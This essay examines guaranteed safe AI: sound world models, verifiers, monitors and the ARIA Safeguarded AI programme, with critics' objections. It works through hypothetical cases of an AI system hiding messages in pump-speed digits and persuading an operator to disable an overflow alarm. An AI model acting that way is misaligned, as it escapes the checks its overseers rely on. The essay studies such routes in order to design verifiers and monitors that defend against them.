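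Intervals can also cover uncertainty about which causal model is correct. Many structural causal models fit the same Markov decision process but give different probabilities for what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates an interval for each of these probabilities and finds the policy with the best worst case. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the method to processes whose probabilities are estimated from limited data. In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Lally, Kazemi and colleagues combine a similar approach with nondeterministic equations and test it on a simulator of sepsis treatment in which diabetes is a hidden common cause.

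### Sound bounds that may be too loose to use

David Dalrymple (davidad) defended this kind of guarantee in an online discussion of his plan for safe AI. A critic doubted that model checking, which verifies a system by examining its possible states, could work even in principle for a model of the world, because the model would have too many states and actions. The critic argued that one could either check as many as feasible and miss the rest, or group them and depend on the quality of the grouping.

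Dalrymple agreed that verification would have to reduce uncountable state spaces to finite ones, that AI would probably learn most of these reductions, and that tighter bounds would take more computing time. But he argued that a finite calculation can still give a bound guaranteed to hold for the uncountable model, and gave interval Markov decision processes as an example. If the bound is too loose to justify trusting an AI system's policy, nobody deploys the policy, and the result is "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for a runaway increase in an AI's power. The critic found this answer convincing.

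Bian and Abate give a small example that supports Dalrymple's claim about soundness. Their detailed weather model records whether it rains each day and the humidity, which can be any number from 0 up to 1. The coarse model divides humidity into 1,000 bands, so it has 2,000 states. Starting from a dry day with a humidity of 0.5, it gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive days of rain in the next three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658.

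The critic's concern about the grouping still applies in two ways. Training alone doesn't guarantee that a learned grouping is sound, so somebody has to prove the inclusion for it. A sound grouping can also give bounds that are too loose to be useful. For example, a model that allows the lift to carry any load is sound, but we can't use it to prove that any box is safe.

The number of coarse states grows quickly as the bounds tighten. Bian and Abate's theorems would require about 200,000 humidity bands to keep the weather model's error below 1% over 1,000 days. With ten continuous quantities instead of one, halving the width of every band multiplies the number of coarse states by 1,024. Dalrymple conceded that existing model-checking methods are unlikely to scale well. He expected to need powerful AI to help find proofs, and regarded a framework for building world models out of parts as the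 hard part of the plan.

The claim that failure would be harmless also assumes that people won't deploy a system without a proof. If proofs based on sound models keep failing for useful systems, developers will be tempted to narrow the intervals until a proof succeeds, and the narrowed model may no longer be sound.

A better response to a failed proof is to check whether the danger is real. The coarse model usually provides a path to a bad state, which the modeller can try to reproduce in the detailed model. If nine particular boxes weigh 530 kg, the danger is real. If they weigh 450 kg, the modeller can add a variable for whether the boxes are light or heavy and try the proof again. Each added variable makes the coarse model larger, so the modeller has to choose which details are worth including.

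## Small world models for AI acting on physical and social systems

Modellers can test a suspected danger in a detailed model only if one exists. Nobody has one for a city's traffic or for a conversation, but developers would like to prove that AI systems will drive and talk safely. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues defined in 2024, would base such proofs on a coarse model of an AI system's surroundings.

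### World model, safety specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system controls the pumps that fill a town's water tank. Under these proposals, its developers would need:

- A world model, which describes how the pumps and the town's water use change the amount of water in the tank.
- A safety specification, for example that the tank overflows with a probability of at most one in a million per year.
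- A verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI system's outputs meet the specification according to the world model.

The AI system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, so nobody has to understand how the system chose them. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit. Such an estimate approaches the right value as the verifier gets more computing time, but may still be wrong when the system has to act.

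The definition requires the world model to cover all "potential future effects" of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them conservatively "if feasible". Where over-approximation isn't feasible, the proof needs some other limit on the model's error.

Joseph Halpern, who developed tau-abstraction and stricter versions of it with Beckers, also co-wrote this paper. The paper takes its concept of a sound abstraction from research on simulation relations rather than from that work, but it cites Halpern and Beckers's attempts to define harm as a possible basis for safety specifications.

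Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table starts with the least.

| World model | What we rely on when we trust it |
|---|---|
| A trained black-box simulator | Its past predictions |
| Causal models generated by machine learning | Also whether they give enough probability to models that scientists have proposed |
| Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgment |
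| Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws and the proof |
| None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the proof |

One system can combine several of these, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

### Evidence without a detailed model

The definitions of abstraction compare a coarse model with a detailed one. When an AI acts on a physical or social system, the world itself takes the place of the detailed model. A tau-abstraction requires agreement in every context under every allowed intervention. We can check this in a simulation by rerunning the same context with a different intervention, but we can't rerun a day in a real town. There we can compare only frequencies over many days, which is the weaker kind of agreement that an exact transformation requires. The remaining evidence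 that the coarse model is faithful has to come from experiments, physics or simulators.

Experiments cover only the interventions and contexts that somebody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. A vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of doing this, so the test rules out with 95% confidence only failure rates above about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues are therefore generous when they say we can conclude that the rate is probably less than one per million miles.

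Physics provides stronger evidence, because people have tested its laws under a huge range of conditions. The paper argues that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. One could therefore prove that a world model is a sound abstraction of these laws, and specify that the AI system must not take anything outside the domains where the laws hold. The obstacle is the amount of computation, so the paper suggests building the model in layers, as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. This is realistic for the volume of water in a tank, which depends only on inflow and outflow, but nobody can derive from particle physics how many people will water their gardens on a hot day.

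Simulators can be useful without being accurate in every detail. Google DeepMind trained a robot to play table tennis in a simulated arena, where the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat was hardest to model. A simplified model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This model has no proven error bound, but the robot only loses points when it makes a mistake. In a safety proof, the simulator's mismatch with reality adds to the coarse model's error.

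A learned world model can also predict well and still be unsuitable for a proof. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions. Engineers need to know the causal effect of worsening visibility on the risk. They also need to know the conditions under which that effect holds, and Zou notes that the model often leaves out these operating assumptions.

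### Outputs that act on omitted variables

Suppose the water system has three pumps, each with ten speeds. The AI system has 1,000 possible outputs, and engineers can work out what each one does to the tank. If the AI system can also send the operator a 100-word message, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages. It could use some of them to tell the operator that the overflow alarm is faulty and should be switched off.

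What the messages act on is a bigger problem than how many there are. If a variable affects others, a modeller can drop it only if no allowed intervention sets it. For example, the operator's trust in the alarm affects whether anyone responds to it. The modeller can leave this trust out while the AI system controls only the pumps, but not once the AI system can write to the operator, because a message could change that trust. A world model could therefore be exact for one version of the AI system and wrong for the next, even though the tank, the alarm and the operator haven't changed.

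The AI system could also hide text in numbers, such as the last few digits of pump speeds that the operator reads to six decimal places. Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the guaranteed safe AI paper, suggests requiring a proof that an output is the only correct solution to the task. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. Developers could relax this requirement by allowing a limited number of acceptable outputs. With 1,024 of them, the system's choice conveys at most 10 bits.

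The proof of uniqueness has to cover the output in full detail. If it shows only that 12 units is the only correct total flow, the AI system can still choose which pumps supply it.

### When an AI system picks the implementation

Many coarse actions are ambiguous in this way. Suppose a delivery robot has 10,000 possible routes to an address. Its world model records only whether the parcel arrives and whether anyone gets hurt, and predicts that nobody will. This is correct for 9,999 routes, but the other one crosses a school playground at break time, where the robot is certain to injure somebody. If an unpredicted injury counts as an error of 1 and every route is equally likely, the model's average error is only 0.0001.

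But the robot looks for the fastest route, which may well be the one across the playground because all the others go around it. Suppose the robot considers some routes at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the fastest.

| Routes considered | Risk if danger is unrelated to speed | Risk if the dangerous route is the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
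| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 99.3% |

Choosing the best of n random candidates multiplies the risk by at most n. A robot that compares all 10,000 routes is certain to take the dangerous one if it is the fastest. This can happen without a harmful goal or any change in the world model's average error. For a system that searches, the error that matters is the largest one among the implementations it can find, which here is 1. Testers who pick routes at random would need about 30,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of finding the dangerous route.

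Safety specifications have the same weakness. Harm is hard to define, so a developer might substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can track harm reliably in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimizes for it, an instance of Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at planning.

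They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it is under less pressure to keep optimizing. For example, the developers could ask the robot to deliver within an hour instead of as fast as possible, and let it take the first suitable route it finds. If half of the routes are suitable, including the one across the playground, and the robot tries them in random order, the risk that it crosses the playground is one in 5,000. That is much better than near certainty, but still twice the risk of choosing any route at random.

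### When people respond to a policy

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effects of new policies from relationships in past economic data, an objection economists call the Lucas critique. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships that the prediction relies on.

A simple example has one equation, with all quantities in percent:

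unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for years and people expect it to be 2%. A coarse model that omits expectations fits the data with the equation unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The government raises inflation to 6% because the model predicts that unemployment will fall to 3%. Unemployment does fall to 3% at first, but it returns to 5% once people expect 6% inflation, while inflation stays at 6%.

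Raising inflation does lower unemployment for a while, as a short experiment would have confirmed, so the coarse model hasn't confused correlation with causation. It correctly predicts the effects of brief surprises but fails for lasting policies, because only a lasting policy changes the omitted variable.

AI systems can cause such changes themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them. A million safe miles from the early days would then no longer show that the vehicles are safe. Suppose 1% of drivers cut in front of such a car during its trials. If drivers learn that it always brakes, that share might rise to 20%. More data from before they learned this wouldn't reveal the increase. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

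One response is to model expectations explicitly, which works if the modeller knows how people form them. The paper argues that probably no one could build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general AI system. It therefore recommends allowing a set of possible behaviors. In the inflation example, we could let expected inflation be anything from 2% to 6%. With actual inflation at 6%, unemployment is then between 3% and 5%, so we can prove that it won't exceed 5% but not that it will fall below 4%.

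The set of drivers' possible reactions has to include some that nobody has seen yet, but if it includes any driver swerving into the car at any moment, we can't prove that the car is safe, whatever its speed.

### Critics and defenders

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through models that approximate it. Dickson thinks the most serious threats involve systems that are too complex to model and whose starting conditions nobody could measure in enough detail. For example, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier before the dangerous systems arrive.

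Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper took shape, and its authors invited him to join them, but he doesn't believe its core claims. He objects that the weights of large neural networks are intractable, that reality is complicated and partly unknown, and that AI systems restricted to solving formal problems would be unstable and uncompetitive. He also accuses advocates of discussing closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, then switching to current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He considers it absurd to claim that developers can find over-approximations that are both sound and informative, and wants to see a working demonstration. Another critic asked how one would even begin to over-approximate human psychology.

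The objection about weights is the easiest to answer. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replies that the verifier checks each proposed action and its proof, so nobody has to prove anything about the network that produced them. The difficulty then lies in the world model, where the other objections apply.

Ammann's main reply is that a guarantee needs a sound model, which is easier to build than a precise one. To keep a machine below 50 degrees, for example, we don't have to predict its exact temperature. To rule out that a virus infects people, Ammann proposes checking every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling only the small patch of membrane where they meet. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximations usually rule out some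 safe cases.

This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but the result depends on the specification as well as the model. A virus that kills wheat could pass the test, and so could a harmful substance that never enters a cell. The test also needs a sound model of how proteins interact, which is a hard problem.

Omohundro suggests restricting outputs instead, so that a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Checking a sequence against the list requires no model of the human body. The world model only has to cover the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, but it can do so slowly and without an AI system searching for a sequence that the board will misjudge.

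Defenders such as Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that the verifier consider a set or distribution of world models, because machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Suppose we give 90% probability to a model in which a plan has a one-in-a-million risk, and 10% to a model in which the risk is 5%. The overall risk is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the pessimistic model. Combining models prevents false confidence when at least one of them includes the danger, but it doesn't help if, for example, every model of a gas grill omits oxygen.

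Another proposal shortens the period the proof must cover. Suppose the water tank can hold 100 cubic metres, the pumps add at most 10 per minute, and a simple backup controller needs one minute to stop them. As long as the tank contains no more than 90, the backup can prevent an overflow. The verifier therefore needs to check only that the AI system's next action will leave the volume at 90 or less, and it hands control to the backup if the action won't. At 84 cubic metres, the AI system may add 5, which leaves 89. If it proposes to add 8, the backup takes over, and the volume can't exceed 94.

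The proof no longer depends on the AI system's long-term plans, but the model's errors can still build up over many separately verified steps unless new observations reveal them in time.

For this reason, defenders want monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If a pipe leaks and the tank fills more slowly than predicted, the monitor can switch to a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the backup must suit the domain, since simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor tests whether that condition holds. Monitors can detect changes only in what they measure, and they help only if there is time to react. For example, a sensor on the tank would not detect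 the AI system persuading the operator to ignore the alarm.

The paper also argues more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, although other approaches don't usually offer a quantitative guarantee. The paper then argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate about only one plan that works, while a safety proof needs a model that is accurate, or at least cautious, about every plan the verifier might approve. The AI system's own model may also be one that people can't audit.

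The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots and doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. The table shows why conversation is much harder than these domains, using the four premises needed for a proof about a coarse model to apply to the world.

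| Premise | Filling a water tank | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with reality | Volume depends on inflow and outflow | No known equations predict how words change what people do |
| The action is an allowed intervention | Three pumps with ten speeds each | Any text |
| The model covers the context | Water use between zero and what the pipes can carry | Any reader in any situation |
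| The model marks every dangerous state | Volume above 100 cubic metres | People disagree about what counts as harm |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification forbidding a chatbot from giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all kinds of facts. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

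This leaves Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about importance partly unanswered. If guarantees work only in narrow domains, they don't make general-purpose chatbots safe, and companies already offer those chatbots to the public. Ammann argues that securing power grids, software and laboratories would limit the damage that any AI system or its users could do. That is a reason to pursue guarantees, but limiting damage is a more modest aim than guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI.

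### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and led. It began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop such guarantees for particular applications.

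The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI systems because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications, partly because its hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false.

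In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to put AI behind verifiers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As of early December 2026, Ammann directs the programme and Dalrymple is an adviser. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

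Theoretical work on world models continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams tasked with creating languages in which people can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. The earlier application projects also run to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

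The change of direction is sensible if time is short, because proofs about software need the smallest world models. But it also postpones demonstrating an AI system that does useful work in a physical or social setting with a guarantee that holds, which would best answer the programme's critics.

### Cheaper proofs put more weight on the model

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialized labor. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because a small, trusted program can check every proof. If an AI system produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the system tries again.

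Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs calling the libraries at 239 particular points won't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

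In terms of the theory of abstraction, the entry points and the size limit define the allowed interventions, and the modelled processor and operating system are the world model. The proofs don't cover an input of 65 megabytes, or a real chip that behaves differently from the modelled one.

Making proofs easier to produce does not close such gaps. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, observe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, modelling, and choosing abstractions and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about the technology but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Ammann draws a similar conclusion for the ARIA programme, which is developing ways for people to audit specifications and assumptions while AI systems do the proving.

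A model's assumptions can fail even in a system designed to be predictable, such as computer memory. Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. In some chips, however, reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. Ordinary programs rarely do this, so the model's average error is tiny, but an attacker can do it deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to the physical level, beginning with simple components such as sensors and memory.

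Proofs that are easy to produce can also help improve world models. A developer can check the same plan against 100 models instead of one and examine every case in which the proof fails. But a developer can also try 100 models and publish only the one in which the plan is safe. A proof checker would accept that proof because it is valid. To prevent this, someone other than the developer could finalize the world model before the search for a proof begins, just as researchers should finalize an abstraction map before they test it.
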